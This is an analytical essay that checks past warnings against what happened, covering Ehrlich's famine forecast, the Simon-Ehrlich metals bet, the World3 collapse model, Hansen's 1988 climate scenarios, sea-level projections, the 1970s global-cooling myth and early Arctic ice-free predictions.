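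Ehrlich's remedy, population control, could not have worked in time, even where governments used force. Preventing a birth in 1970 would have saved very little food by 1975, and Ehrlich wrote that even drastic measures "need decades to work". He also supported ending food aid to countries that seemed beyond hope, which would probably have caused more deaths.

Hundreds of millions of deaths would have been unlikely even without the new seeds. Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin estimated in *Science* in 2003 that if poor countries had never received the seeds, people there would have had about 14% fewer calories in 2000, and tens of millions more small children would have been malnourished. Taking 14% off the late-1990s figure for developing countries leaves about 2,300 calories a day, still more than they had in the mid-1960s. Farmers would have ploughed more land and countries would have imported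 more grain. South Asia had the least to spare in the 1970s, so the new wheat may well have averted a serious famine there, but most of the worldwide catastrophe Ehrlich described was a false alarm.

### How people judged Ehrlich when he died

Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93. One of the harshest obituaries, *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* in the libertarian magazine Reason, called him "never right but never in doubt" and mentioned the bet on metal prices that he lost to the economist Julian Simon. It reported that the undernourished share of people in developing countries had fallen from 37% around 1970 to 8.2% in 2024. The 8.2% figure is the FAO's estimate for the whole world, so the fall in developing countries was somewhat smaller, though still very large.

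Bauch's more interesting objection was that populations were growing because fewer people were dying, which meant that food, medicine and sanitation were improving. Ehrlich treated this growth as a sign that the progress was about to reverse. His answer was that medicine had cut deaths faster than farmers could raise output. That argument was reasonable in 1968, but the harvests of the next few years were evidence against it.

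Ehrlich's defenders mostly stopped defending the famine prediction and argued that people should remember him for other things. Stanford University's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026) focused on his research, including a 1964 paper with Peter Raven on how plants and the insects that eat them shape each other's evolution. Nater conceded that the death toll was far below his prediction and criticised his openness to coercion. She argued that producing the extra food had damaged the environment through deforestation, pollution and the loss of species. A Washington Post editorial had accused him of distracting people from problems such as climate change and disease, and she objected that he had written about both. *The Population Bomb* does discuss carbon dioxide and a possible flu pandemic, though Ehrlich could not say in 1968 whether pollution would warm or cool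 the planet.

Kovarik, a historian of communications and the environment, judged the warnings overstated but "at least plausible at the time". He pointed out that Borlaug agreed with Ehrlich about population. When Borlaug accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, he said the new crops had won only "a breathing space" and could provide enough food for three decades if countries made full use of them. After that, he warned, the gains would not last unless people had fewer children. Birth rates have fallen steeply since then, as he said they needed to, and food supply per person has continued to rise beyond his three decades.

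Ehrlich never accepted that he had been wrong about the main point. According to an encyclopedia article on *The Population Bomb*, the Ehrlichs admitted in 2009 that their scenarios were "way off, especially in their timing", because they had underestimated the resilience of the world system. Kovarik reports that Ehrlich called the book "way too optimistic" that same year. Ehrlich later said that timing means something different to an ecologist than to most people.

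More than half a century after Ehrlich's book, no famine on the scale he predicted has come. Environmental damage may still cause one, and that warning remains untested. A forecast can be right about an event and wrong about its date, as the Parkfield earthquake forecast was. But the date was essential to Ehrlich's case, because he argued that famine was unavoidable since there was no time left to prevent it. Ewell, the expert he quoted on India, said the country could feed another 200 million people by 2000, and perhaps by 1990. He doubted only that it could learn the new techniques by 1980.

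## Did the world run short of resources?

Ehrlich expected a growing population to run short of raw materials as well as food, and in 1980 he bet money on it. The economist Julian Simon took the other side because he thought shortages tend to correct themselves. When a material becomes expensive, people use less of it, recycle it, look for new deposits and invent substitutes, and Simon expected the price to end up lower than before. He offered to bet that raw materials would not become more expensive in the long run, and he let Ehrlich choose the materials and any period longer than a year.

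### How Ehrlich lost $576.07

Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Holdren and John Harte, chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a period of ten years from 29 September 1980. On paper, they bought $200 worth of each metal. If the same quantities cost more in 1990, after allowing for inflation, Simon would pay them the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay Simon. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, compare Simon to an investor who sells borrowed shares hoping the price will fall. He could win only a limited amount, because prices cannot go below zero, but there was no limit to what he could lose.

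Tin illustrates the calculation. It cost $8.72 a pound in 1980, so $200 bought about 23 pounds. In 1990 tin cost $3.88 a pound, and the same 23 pounds were worth $89. American consumer prices had risen by about 58% in the meantime, so the tin would have had to be worth $316 to keep its value, $227 more than it was.

The whole basket of metals originally cost $1,000, or about $1,580 in 1990 dollars, and its price fell to about $1,004. Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for the difference, $576.07. HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight* reports that the real price of the basket fell by 36%. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) subtracts the $576 from the original $1,000. That would make the fall 58%, but the cheque was in 1990 dollars and the $1,000 was not adjusted for inflation.

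All five metals had become cheaper in real terms. Tin fell by 72% and nickel by only 3.5%, according to Fitzpatrick and Spohn's *A 25th Anniversary Redux of the Simon and Ehrlich Global Sustainability Wager*. Tin fell partly for the reasons Simon gave, as miners found rich new deposits in Brazil and manufacturers switched to aluminium and plastic packaging. But an international agreement had also been keeping tin off the market to hold up the price, and when the agreement collapsed in 1985, the price more than halved within months.

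Simon was also lucky in his starting date. Sabin (2013), in *Betting the Future of the Planet*, points out that the bet began in 1980, after a decade of mostly rising metal prices, and doubts that Simon would have won if it had started in a different year.

### Who would have won at other times?

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill*, replayed the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 periods, with an average gain of 12.8%. The 1980s were among his 15 worst periods. But the periods overlap, so the data contain only about ten separate decades, and chance alone could easily produce six wins in ten.

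HumanProgress, which favours Simon, extended the data to 2019 and divided the prices by workers' hourly pay instead of adjusting them for inflation. On that measure, Simon would have won 54.2% of the time. Dividing by pay makes his record look better because wages rose much faster than other prices. Workers can afford more metal, but they can also afford more of most things, so the result is weak evidence about metal in particular.

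The long-run trend is more informative than the count of wins. Our World in Data found that the real prices of the five metals have fluctuated since 1900 without changing much overall, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* (Kirchner, 2025) found that only copper and chromium cost more in 2024 than in 1980, though its tungsten prices stop in 2019. It also cites evidence that a broader group of 42 commodities has become slightly more expensive since 1950. None of this looks like the steep rise Ehrlich expected, so his warning about metals was overstated.

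### Metal prices and environmental harm

Ehrlich said afterwards that the bet meant nothing, because what worried him most was the planet's declining capacity to absorb human damage. That argument suited him after he lost, but metal prices are a poor measure of that damage. James Salzman, a law professor and friend of Ehrlich's, explains why in Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026). Nobody owns clean air or a stable climate, so nobody charges for using them up. A smelter that releases its sulphur dioxide instead of paying to capture it can sell copper more cheaply, and the price of copper may then fall as the damage grows.

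Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider later offered Simon a second bet, on 15 trends they expected to worsen between 1994 and 2004, including temperature, carbon dioxide, Asian air pollution and cropland per person. Simon refused, objecting that the trends were only indirect measures of human welfare. He compared the offer to betting on the weather at the Olympics instead of the athletes' performances. He would have lost on 11 of the 15 trends. His objection was fair for some of them, such as cropland, since farmers need less land per person when yields rise, but polluted air harms people directly.

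Some people argued that Ehrlich should have bet on a physical measure, such as the quality of the ore being mined. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows (1991) reported this argument among several others and thought all of them were probably partly right. She contrasted Ehrlich's bet with one that James Hansen won a few months later, which was about rising temperatures, the subject of his warnings. Hansen had wagered $100 that 1990, 1991 or 1992 would be the warmest year on record by three separate measures, and 1990 was.

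### How World3 produces a collapse

Meadows was also the lead author of *The Limits to Growth* (1972), the best-known warning that the world economy would outgrow its resources. She wrote it with Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Club of Rome, an international group. They based it on World3, a computer model that simulates population, industry, farming, pollution and non-renewable resources from 1900 to 2100.

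World3 consists of stocks, which are quantities that build up or run down, and the flows that change them. For example, births add to the stock of people and deaths reduce it, while investment adds factories and machines and wear removes them. Some of the links between them form feedback loops. More factories produce more goods, some of which are used to build still more factories, so industry grows exponentially. Other loops restrain growth, as when hunger raises the death rate.

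The decisive loop in World3's standard run involves resources. Companies use the easiest deposits first, so the remaining ones take more equipment to exploit. In the model, obtaining resources takes 5% of industrial capital while more than 60% of the original stock is left, 20% when 40% is left, and half when 30% is left. Every $3 of capital not used to obtain resources produces $1 of goods a year, and capital lasts 14 years on average. Industry must therefore reinvest about 23% of its output to replace what wears out when resources are plentiful, but 43% when obtaining them takes half its capital. Once industry cannot invest that much, its capital shrinks and output falls, which leaves even less to invest.

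Delays turn this slowdown into an overshoot, meaning growth past the level the world can sustain. Pollution takes about twenty years to have its full effect on health and crops. Population keeps growing for decades after families become smaller, because many young people have yet to have children. In the standard run, which continues the relationships of 1900 to 1970, industrial output peaks early in the twenty-first century. Farms then lose the fertiliser and machinery they depend on, food and medical care become scarce, and the population falls as death rates rise.

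Doubling the resources in the model changed the cause of the collapse but did not prevent it. Industry grew larger, and pollution then ruined the harvests. In other runs, people limited births and investment from 1975, and no collapse followed. The warning was therefore conditional, and it concerned mass death and economic collapse, not extinction. *The Limits to Growth* projected that growth would end within a hundred years if nothing changed, but said that its model could not give exact dates.

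### Did the book predict that resources would run out by 2000?

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) includes a table of how long known reserves would last. The known copper would last 36 years at a constant rate of use, or 21 years if use kept growing by 4.6% a year. Critics often misread the second figure as a prediction that copper would run out in 1993. The same table shows that five times as much copper would last 48 years at that growth rate.

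Five times the copper lasts little more than twice as long because consumption keeps growing. If a reserve would last *s* years at constant use, and use grows at a rate *r*, it lasts ln(1 + *rs*)/*r* years. *The Limits to Growth* uses the table to illustrate this effect of growth. Its standard run assumes a much larger supply, enough for 250 years at the 1970 rate of use, and the collapse comes after 2000.

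### Nordhaus's criticism

In *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973), William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize, attacked the model by Jay Forrester on which the *Limits* team had built. Nordhaus complained that Forrester had not tested his assumptions against data, that the model had no prices to encourage people to replace scarce materials, and that it left out continuing technical progress. He also argued that its population equations conflicted with evidence that birth rates fall as countries get richer. Forrester and two colleagues replied that Nordhaus had changed one influence on births while holding constant others that would have changed with it.

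*Limits* had added technology to World3, including recycling, pollution controls and higher crop yields, and the model still produced a collapse. But most of these were one-off improvements, which exponential growth eventually overtakes. In 1973, researchers at the University of Sussex let the technology keep improving by a per cent or two a year, and this postponed the collapse indefinitely. So the result depends heavily on whether technical progress can keep pace with growth, which had to be assumed. The metals in Ehrlich's bet are a small example of progress keeping pace.

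Nordhaus returned to the subject in 1992 and estimated that limited resources and land would slow economic growth by about a quarter of a percentage point a year, which is a real loss but far from a collapse.

### Fifty years of comparisons with data

Graham Turner, an Australian physicist, compared the book's scenarios with what had happened. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel and colleagues, 2023) recounts that in 2008 he found the standard run was the best fit to thirty years of data, and in 2012 he found the same for forty years. Population, food, services and industrial output had all followed it fairly closely. The resource comparison was weaker, because nobody knows how much remains underground, and Turner had to use a wide range of estimates for fossil fuels.

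*Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) used a later version of World3 and found that the data now best fitted two other scenarios. In one, the world starts with twice the resources and collapses from pollution, and in the other, rapid technical progress leads to a milder decline. Growth in both stops within about a decade of the study. The scenario in which people deliberately stabilise population and industry fitted worst, which is unsurprising, since no government had tried to do so on that scale. This poor fit shows that the warning's condition, a lack of deliberate stabilisation, was met, but it is not evidence that the predicted harm will follow.

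Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to fit the data more closely. The adjusted model still overshot and collapsed, but most peaks were higher and came a few years later. *Limits to Growth Update*, a newsletter article, describes another evaluation that also found a later and more gradual decline.

The original standard run projected that industrial output per person would start falling by about 2015, but it was higher in 2024 than in 2015, so the projected date was too early. Revising a model to fit new data is normal scientific practice, but if every revision moves the collapse later, the warning becomes impossible to refute. The recalibrated version can still be refuted, because if industrial output is still growing steadily in the late 2030s, that version will have been overstated too.

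### Why a good fit cannot confirm the collapse

Two models can fit the same past data and still give very different forecasts. Suppose two quantities start at 1. One grows by 3% a year without limit, while the other grows at almost the same rate at first but slows as it approaches a ceiling of 100. After 50 years the first has reached 4.4 and the second 4.2. That gap is smaller than the uncertainty in many global statistics, so 50 years of such data could not show whether there was a ceiling. After 200 years the first is at about 370 and the second at about 79.

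World3 has the same problem. Its growth before the peak comes from feedback loops that add people and factories, and an economist who expected no collapse would also have predicted growth. The collapse comes from other assumptions, such as how much capital it will take to extract the last third of the world's resources. These assumptions have little effect until resources run low, so a match with earlier data hardly tests them. Nebel and colleagues' result doesn't independently confirm the collapse either, because they kept the structure that produces it and changed only the numbers.

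In a remark that Meadows quotes, Ehrlich compared Simon to a man falling from the top of the Empire State Building who announces, ten floors from the ground, that all is well. Ehrlich was right that a good record does not prove that someone is safe. But we know what will happen to the man because we have seen other things fall and can see the pavement. Watching him pass each floor on schedule would not be enough to tell us. When the predicted disaster has never happened before, a warning needs separate evidence for the step that leads to it, or a prediction about earlier events on which believers and sceptics disagree. For example, if AI systems keep improving as fast as Yudkowsky and Soares fear, that will make superintelligence more likely, but it will not show that superintelligence would kill everyone.

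## How accurate were early climate projections?

Climate modellers had to wait only a few decades to find out whether they were right, whereas nobody can check the collapse in World3 until resources run low. In 1970 the world appeared to have been cooling for about thirty years. Anyone who extended that trend would have forecast more cooling, and a cautious person would have forecast no change. Most modellers forecast warming, which a sceptic would not have predicted.

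### Separating the physics from the emissions

A climate projection starts with an assumption about what people will emit. Modellers use this to calculate how much of each gas will build up in the air, and then the resulting change in the Earth's energy balance, called radiative forcing and measured in watts per square metre. The model then calculates how much the surface will warm. If people burn less coal than expected, the projected temperature will be wrong even if the physics is perfect. A model with poor physics may also produce the right temperature by luck.

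In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues tested the two parts separately. They looked for early papers that projected both temperature and carbon dioxide, and found 14 such projections, the oldest from 1970. They added three from the first reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. They then compared each projection with what happened from its publication to 2017, or to the last year it covered.

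Ten of the 17 projections matched the observed warming within the margin of error. Four were too high and three were too low.

To test the physics alone, the researchers calculated how much warming each projection implied for a given amount of forcing:

implied warming per doubling of CO2 = 3.7 × (temperature change ÷ forcing change)

The 3.7 is the forcing, in watts per square metre, that comes from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Suppose a modeller expected forcing to rise by 1.5 watts over thirty years and the temperature to rise by 0.75 °C. The implied warming is 3.7 × 0.75 ÷ 1.5, or 1.85 °C. If forcing actually rose by 1 watt and the temperature by 0.5 °C, the modeller overestimated the warming by half. But the real figures also give 1.85 °C, so the physics was right and the whole error came from the assumed emissions. (The eventual warming from a doubling would be larger, because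 the oceans take a long time to heat up.)

By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The measure did more than excuse failures, because it also exposed a lucky success. In 1970 the American climatologist J. Murray Mitchell projected the temperature accurately, but his projection failed this second test. Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?*, explains that Mitchell had made the climate too sensitive and the forcing too small, and the two errors cancelled out. Several other modellers of the 1970s were lucky in the same way, to a lesser degree. They ignored the heat that the deep ocean absorbs, which made their projected warming too fast, and they left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made it too slow.

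Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than forecasting no change. The average was 0.69 with or without the correction. Scientists are unsure exactly how much forcing there has been, and this extra uncertainty makes it easier for a projection to count as consistent, which may explain some of the rise from 10 to 14.

Projections can easily beat a forecast of no change once warming is well under way, so the earliest successes are the most impressive. J. S. Sawyer of Britain's Meteorological Office predicted in 1972 that the world would warm by 0.6 °C by 2000, and it warmed by about 0.5 °C. Schmidt thinks Sawyer was somewhat fortunate to get so close. One of the projections that James Hansen and his colleagues published in 1981 had the best direct score, 0.93. RealClimate (2012), a blog written by climate scientists,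 points out that the northern hemisphere was then still cooling and the world was cooler than in the early 1940s. Scientists at the oil company Exxon were making similar projections in private.

Any conditional warning can be divided this way if people can measure the condition. Greenhouse gases built up a little each year, so climatologists could test their physics long before the predicted damage occurred. Researchers disagree about how much they can learn about a superintelligence from today's AI systems.

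### Hansen's three scenarios

The most disputed projections are the ones Hansen showed the Senate in June 1988. In Scenario A, emissions grew by about 1.5% a year indefinitely. In Scenario B they grew more slowly, and in Scenario C greenhouse gases stopped increasing after 2000. Hansen's scientific paper said that Scenario A must eventually be "on the high side of reality" and called Scenario B "perhaps the most plausible". But in his testimony, reprinted in part by Salem Press, he described Scenario A as "business as usual". Many listeners must have taken that as his forecast, so Hansen was partly to blame for the confusion that followed.

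Ten years later the climatologist Patrick Michaels told Congress that Hansen's model had predicted 0.45 °C of warming by 1997 and that only 0.11 °C had occurred. He called this "an astounding failure", as quoted by Skeptical Science. Michaels had used Scenario A and left out Scenarios B and C. According to dana1981 (2012), a writer for the same website, forcing grew slightly less in that decade than even Scenario C assumed. Steve McIntyre, a prominent critic of climate research, also wrote in Climate Audit's *Thoughts on Hansen et al 1988* that Michaels should have shown all three.

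Thirty years of data allow a better test. The skill scores below and the forcing errors for A and B come from Hausfather and colleagues. The warming rates and the forcing error for C come from RealClimate. The carbon dioxide levels come from *The Hansen forecasts 30 years later*, by two critics, McKitrick and Christy (2018).

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
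| Carbon dioxide in 2017, parts per million | 410 | 403 | 368 | 407 |
| Error in forcing growth | 97% too fast | 27% too fast | about 40% too slow | |
| Warming per decade, 1984–2017 | 0.33 °C | 0.28 °C | 0.16 °C | 0.19–0.21 °C |
| Skill, temperature alone | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.66 | |
| Skill, corrected for forcing | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.28 | |

Hansen's defenders and critics largely agree on the warming rates but disagree about whether it is fair to correct his projections for the difference between predicted and actual forcing. McKitrick and Christy, whose comparison starts in 1982, calculated warming of 0.34, 0.29 and 0.18 °C per decade for Hansen's three scenarios and 0.19 °C per decade for NASA's temperature record. They argue that the correction is unfair because Hansen forecast carbon dioxide well and calculating forcing from gas concentrations is part of the model being tested.

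But the error came mainly from gases other than carbon dioxide. Hansen had overestimated methane and, above all, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer and also trap heat. In Scenario A, emissions of the two main CFCs grew by 3% a year, according to Climate Audit's *Hansen Scenarios A and B* (2008), and Hansen added an allowance for other trace gases. His team designed the scenarios in 1983, four years before governments agreed to restrict CFCs. RealClimate estimates that the error in CFCs was almost as large as Scenario B's total excess forcing. The restrictions therefore averted some of the warming in Scenario B, though their main purpose was to protect the ozone layer.

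McKitrick and Christy's article at first wrongly described Scenario B as including no gases except carbon dioxide. After a reader, Nick Stokes, objected, they corrected the description but kept their conclusion. They added that if CFCs and methane explained the projection's whole error, those gases must be very influential in the model. The gases were very influential, but correcting the projection for emissions that never happened doesn't change the model's physics.

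Scenario B warmed about 54% more than the world did, and its forcing grew 27% faster. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model produced about 21% too much warming for each unit of forcing. This slightly exaggerates the model's error, because the model reports air temperatures everywhere, while the observations use water temperatures at sea. Hausfather and colleagues estimate that allowing for this difference would lower a model's warming by about 7%. That leaves an excess of roughly 13%. They conclude that the forcing caused most of the mismatch, which slightly overstates its share, since by this calculation it caused about half.

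Gavin Schmidt, who also worked on the 2020 study, reached a similar result on RealClimate by a different method. Hansen's model would eventually warm by 4.2 °C if carbon dioxide doubled, and a model with a figure of about 3.6 °C would probably have matched observations better. Schmidt had an interest in the outcome because Hansen used to be his boss, but Schmidt's figures are close to McKitrick and Christy's, so this can hardly have distorted them much.

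Scenario C came closest to the observed temperature although its greenhouse gases stopped rising in 2000. McKitrick and Christy suggest that extra greenhouse gases may have had very little effect after the 1990s. A less surprising explanation is that actual forcing was between that of Scenarios B and C, and a model that was somewhat too sensitive turned C's low forcing into roughly the right amount of warming. The oceans go on warming for years after forcing stops growing, so dividing warming by the change in forcing gives too high a figure. C's poor corrected score is therefore not good evidence about the physics.

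Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who has long studied climate forecasts, replied to Schmidt's article that the 2020 study had confirmed "the Hansen forecasts ran hot". He was right about the temperatures in Scenarios A and B. Patrick Michaels and Ryan Maue made a weaker case in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2018. Their article, which the Center for Jobs reprinted as *Thirty Years On, How Well Do Global Warming Predictions Stand Up?* (2024), presented the scenarios as three paths for carbon dioxide alone. But by 2017 Scenarios A and B differed by only 7 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and most of the difference between them came from other gases.

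Hansen's main claim in 1988 was that the warming under way was not natural, and many of his colleagues thought his 99% confidence went too far. RealClimate compared the temperatures of the time with a later model run that included only natural influences, and found that the world had been warmer than the run's range since about 1978. The model came from Hansen's own institute, but even doubling its estimate of natural variation did not change the result. Hansen's claim about the cause proved correct, though his Scenario B overstated the amount of warming.

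### Sea level and regional tests

Sea level is harder to predict than temperature because it also depends on how fast ice sheets melt and slide into the ocean. In 1996 the IPCC projected that the sea would most likely rise by almost 8 centimetres over the next thirty years. In 2025 Torbjörn Törnqvist and Sönke Dangendorf compared this projection with satellite measurements and found that the sea had risen by about 9 centimetres, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*.

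The IPCC's sea-level projection was less accurate than "spot on" suggests, because two errors partly cancelled out, as they had for Mitchell. The IPCC had underestimated the contribution of the ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres. Since its total was only about 1 centimetre too low, it must have overestimated other contributions, such as the expansion of warming water, by at least 1 centimetre. In the 1990s researchers knew little about how warm seawater can undermine the Antarctic ice from below, and Greenland's ice has also flowed into the sea faster than they expected. Underestimating the ice sheets matters more for the future than for the past, because they hold enough water to raise the sea by many metres. The range of published sea-level projections for this century narrowed until the mid-2000s and has since widened again.

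Newer projections have been tested against shorter records. *Reconciling global mean and regional sea level change in projections and observations* (Wang, Church and colleagues, 2021) compared the IPCC's 2013 sea-level projections with satellite and tide-gauge records for 2007–2018 and found similar global trends. *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* (Camargo, Malagón-Santos and colleagues, 2026) examined the same projections region by region up to 2022. After the researchers filtered the satellite data to remove natural fluctuations such as El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, the projections agreed with the data within their 90% range across 96% of the ocean area studied.

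This result is less impressive than it sounds because, without the filter, the projections were badly wrong in the tropical Pacific and along strong currents. The researchers also tried three filters and preferred the one that brought the data closest to the projections, so their test was not fully independent of the projections.

Projections matched observations less well for the individual causes of sea-level rise than for the total. The IPCC projected that warmer water and changing currents would add about 1.6 millimetres a year, but ocean data showed 0.7. It projected 2.3 millimetres a year from melting ice and other water moving off the land, but the observed figure was 1.8. The two observed figures add up to only 2.5 millimetres a year, while satellites measured a total rise of 3.7, so at least part of the discrepancy must come from the measurements.

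Climate models also make regional errors. Veronika Eyring and colleagues listed several in *Nature Climate Change* in 2019, including a false band of heavy rain south of the equator in the Pacific, an Amazon that is too dry, and water that is too warm on the eastern side of the tropical oceans. Regional errors can cancel out in a global average, so the good record for global temperature is not a reason to trust a model's rainfall forecast for one country.

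### Did scientists predict an ice age in the 1970s?

In *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus*, Peterson, Connolley and Fleck (2008) investigated what climate scientists had written in the years when they supposedly predicted an ice age. People who doubt the warming forecasts often say that scientists made this prediction and then changed their minds. If that were true, climate scientists would have raised a false alarm shortly before their most famous warning.

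The cooling was real. In 1963 Mitchell combined records from nearly 200 weather stations and found that the world had warmed from the 1880s to about 1940 and had cooled since then. Satellites later showed snow and ice spreading across the northern hemisphere, and the winters of 1972 and 1973 were severe in Asia and parts of North America. In 1976 two researchers reported that temperatures in the southern hemisphere had been rising, so most of the cooling was in the north.

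Geologists had worked out that slow changes in the Earth's orbit set the timing of the ice ages. In 1976, one team concluded that the trend over the next several thousand years was towards more ice. They added that their forecast left out human influence and did not cover shorter periods.

Some scientists tried to explain the recent cooling with aerosols, the fine particles of dust and smoke that reflect sunlight. At a symposium in Dallas in 1968, Reid Bryson of the University of Wisconsin showed that dust in the Caucasus had increased along with Russian economic output, and argued that pollution was cooling the planet. But Mitchell calculated that there was too little dust to explain the cooling, though he thought its effect might eventually exceed that of carbon dioxide.

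Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider tried to settle the matter with a model in 1971. Schneider, then at the start of his career, later helped to reduce the estimates of nuclear winter and joined Ehrlich in offering Julian Simon a second bet. Rasool and Schneider found that if aerosols increased fourfold, which "cannot be ruled out as a possibility", the cooling might be enough to trigger an ice age. That increase never came. Their model also greatly underestimated the warming from carbon dioxide because, as Schmidt explains, it left out how the upper atmosphere adjusts and some of the sunlight that water vapour absorbs. Theirs was the only one of the 17 projections that had too little warming by both of Hausfather's measures.

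Critics found mistakes in the paper almost at once, and Schneider helped correct it in 1975. Hansen's group then tested a model against the 1963 eruption of Mount Agung in Bali, which had thrown particles high into the air. The model reproduced the size and timing of the cooling that followed. By 1978 the group had concluded that greenhouse warming was the stronger influence. The next year an American panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5 °C. Its report did not mention the possibility of cooling.

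### Counting the papers

Peterson, Connolley and Fleck searched the archives of *Nature*, the American Meteorological Society and the journal library JSTOR for papers from 1965 to 1979 about the climate of the coming decades or century. They classified 7 as pointing to cooling, 20 as neutral and 44 as pointing to warming. By 1983, other scientists had cited the warming papers 2,043 times and the cooling papers 325 times.

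Many of these papers made no forecast. Because scientists agreed that both carbon dioxide and aerosols were increasing, Peterson and colleagues counted papers that calculated the warming from extra carbon dioxide as warming papers, and those that calculated the cooling from extra aerosols as cooling papers. They counted a paper as neutral if it predicted no change, discussed both influences without concluding which would dominate, or stated that too little was known to make a prediction. The rule treats both sides the same way, but it measures what scientists were studying better than what they expected.

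The balance of papers also changed over time. Up to the end of 1972, the list contains 4 papers on cooling, 6 neutral ones and 9 on warming. From 1973 to 1979, it contains 3 on cooling, 14 neutral ones and 35 on warming. In the early 1970s scientists were divided, with more of them working on warming, and by the end of the decade few still argued for cooling. When the National Defense University surveyed 24 leading climatologists in 1977, just after a very cold American winter, they tended to expect slight warming.

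Kenneth Richard, who writes for the sceptical blog NoTricksZone, counted the papers again and reached the opposite conclusion. *Massive Cover-up Exposed* (Richard, 2020) lists 285 papers from the 1960s to the 1980s, 220 of them from Peterson's period. Richard compares these 220 with Peterson's 44 warming papers and claims an 83% consensus for cooling or for a weak effect of carbon dioxide. He objects that Peterson and his colleagues ignored papers showing that the world had already cooled and that the cooling was doing harm.

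Kirtley (2018), in *The 1970s Global Cooling Zombie Myth*, replied that Richard had changed the question from what scientists expected to what they had observed. One of Richard's examples is a 1972 report that armadillos were retreating from the northern Great Plains. A scientist could report thirty years of cooling and still expect warming, as the British and American forecasters of the time did. Richard also widened the period to thirty years, counted three papers twice and added no warming papers to Peterson's 44, so his percentage compares a broad search for cooling papers with a narrow search for warming papers. By his own headings, only 163 of the 285 papers are about cooling. The rest cover subjects such as uncertainty in models or warm periods in the distant past.

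Two sources that Richard quotes are better evidence than his count. One is a 1985 article by Stewart and Glantz, who thought one could argue that the "prevailing view" in the early 1970s was of a coming ice age. The other is a 1974 CIA report, according to which the British climatologist Hubert Lamb had examined 27 forecasting methods and found that 22 predicted cooling for the rest of the century. Stewart and Glantz were giving an impression rather than a count, and many of the old methods just extended past cycles. Still, this evidence and the early papers on Peterson's list suggest that some respected scientists expected cooling. Their forecasts were wrong, but not everyone in the profession shared them.

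### How the press made the myth

Most people who repeat the ice-age story cite magazines instead of scientific papers. In 1975 *Newsweek* published "The Cooling World", which said a changing climate might bring "a drastic decline" in food production. Harvests had failed in 1972 and grain prices had risen, so readers had good reason to worry about food. The article named four scientists, but Peterson and colleagues found that none of them forecast the climate. Three described the cooling that had already happened, and the fourth discussed farming.

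Other magazines made an ice age that might be centuries away sound only decades away. *Science Digest* told its readers in 1973 to prepare for another ice age, but said later in the article that it might arrive in 200 to 2,000 years. *Time* suggested in 1974 that strange weather might be a sign of a coming ice age. The only scientist it named as making a projection, Donald Gilman of the National Weather Service, thought the cooling might be temporary.

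Cold winters gave reporters a reason to write about the climate, and a coming ice age made a better headline than a dispute about dust. But even the press did not agree on cooling. In 1975 *The New York Times* ran two articles by the same reporter, one with a headline saying major cooling might be ahead and the other about a warming trend. The book *Hothouse Earth* came out that year, and *The Cooling*, whose author thought billions might die by 2050, came out the next. Bryson, the best-known scientist on the cooling side, warned in his preface to *The Cooling* that he could accept very few of its pages without question.

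Politicians later made the record look more one-sided by cutting quotations short. In 2003 James Schlesinger, a former energy secretary, quoted a 1972 report by the National Science Board as saying that the present warm period should be coming to an end, "leading into the next glacial age". He stopped before the words "some 20,000 years from now". In the next sentence, the report said it was possible, or even likely, that human activity had already put the climate on a different path. Senator James Inhofe repeated the shortened quotation on the Senate floor that year.

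## Which climate warnings went too far?

Campaigners and reporters have distorted climate warnings too, usually by dropping a condition or presenting a deadline for action as the date of a disaster. The IPCC's assessments, which hundreds of scientists write and review, contain few of the claims people now mock. But some failed predictions came from scientists.

### An Arctic without summer ice

In December 2007, three months after Arctic sea ice had shrunk to a record low, Wieslaw Maslowski of the Naval Postgraduate School told a scientific meeting that his team projected ice-free summers by 2013. He said even this date might be too cautious, because the projection left out the latest losses. Two years later, at the UN climate conference in Copenhagen, Al Gore cited Maslowski for a 75% chance that the ice would vanish in some summer months within five to seven years. Maslowski told *The Times*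 he did not know where the figure came from and would never give such an exact likelihood. Gore's office replied that Maslowski had used it in conversation some years before. Peter Wadhams, an ocean physicist at Cambridge, predicted in 2012 that the summer ice would be gone by 2015 or 2016.

Scientists call the Arctic ice-free when less than 1 million square kilometres of ice remains. The September minimum fell to about 3.4 million in 2012 but stayed above 4 million in each of the next four years. Gore may have misquoted the odds, but Maslowski himself predicted the early date, and that prediction was overstated.

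The IPCC's models, by contrast, had underestimated the loss of Arctic sea ice. Julienne Stroeve and colleagues reported in 2007 that September ice had shrunk by 7.8% a decade since 1953, while the models had simulated an average decline of 2.5%. In 2021 the IPCC expected at least one practically ice-free September before 2050. The forecasters who gave early dates were right that the ice was shrinking, but they expected it to disappear too soon.

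### Deadlines for action

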